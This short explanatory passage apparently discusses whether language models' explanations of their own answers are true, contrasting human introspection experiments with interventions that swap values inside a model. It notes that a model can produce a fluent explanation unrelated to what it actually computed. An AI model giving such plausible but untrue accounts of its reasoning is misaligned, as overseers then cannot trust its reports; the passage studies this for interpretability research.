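Experiments on people show that a fluent, sincere explanation can be wrong, and that reports of current thoughts are usually better evidence than reasons given later. Experiments with readers show which explanations help people predict a model's behavior. Neither kind of experiment can establish whether a model's explanation of a particular answer is true, because a model trained on human explanations can produce a good one regardless of what it did internally.

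If a model explains that it reached "radon" through Tesla's age at death, researchers can test the explanation by swapping the age inside the model, as they swapped the spider for an ant. Asking the model again would not settle whether the explanation is true.
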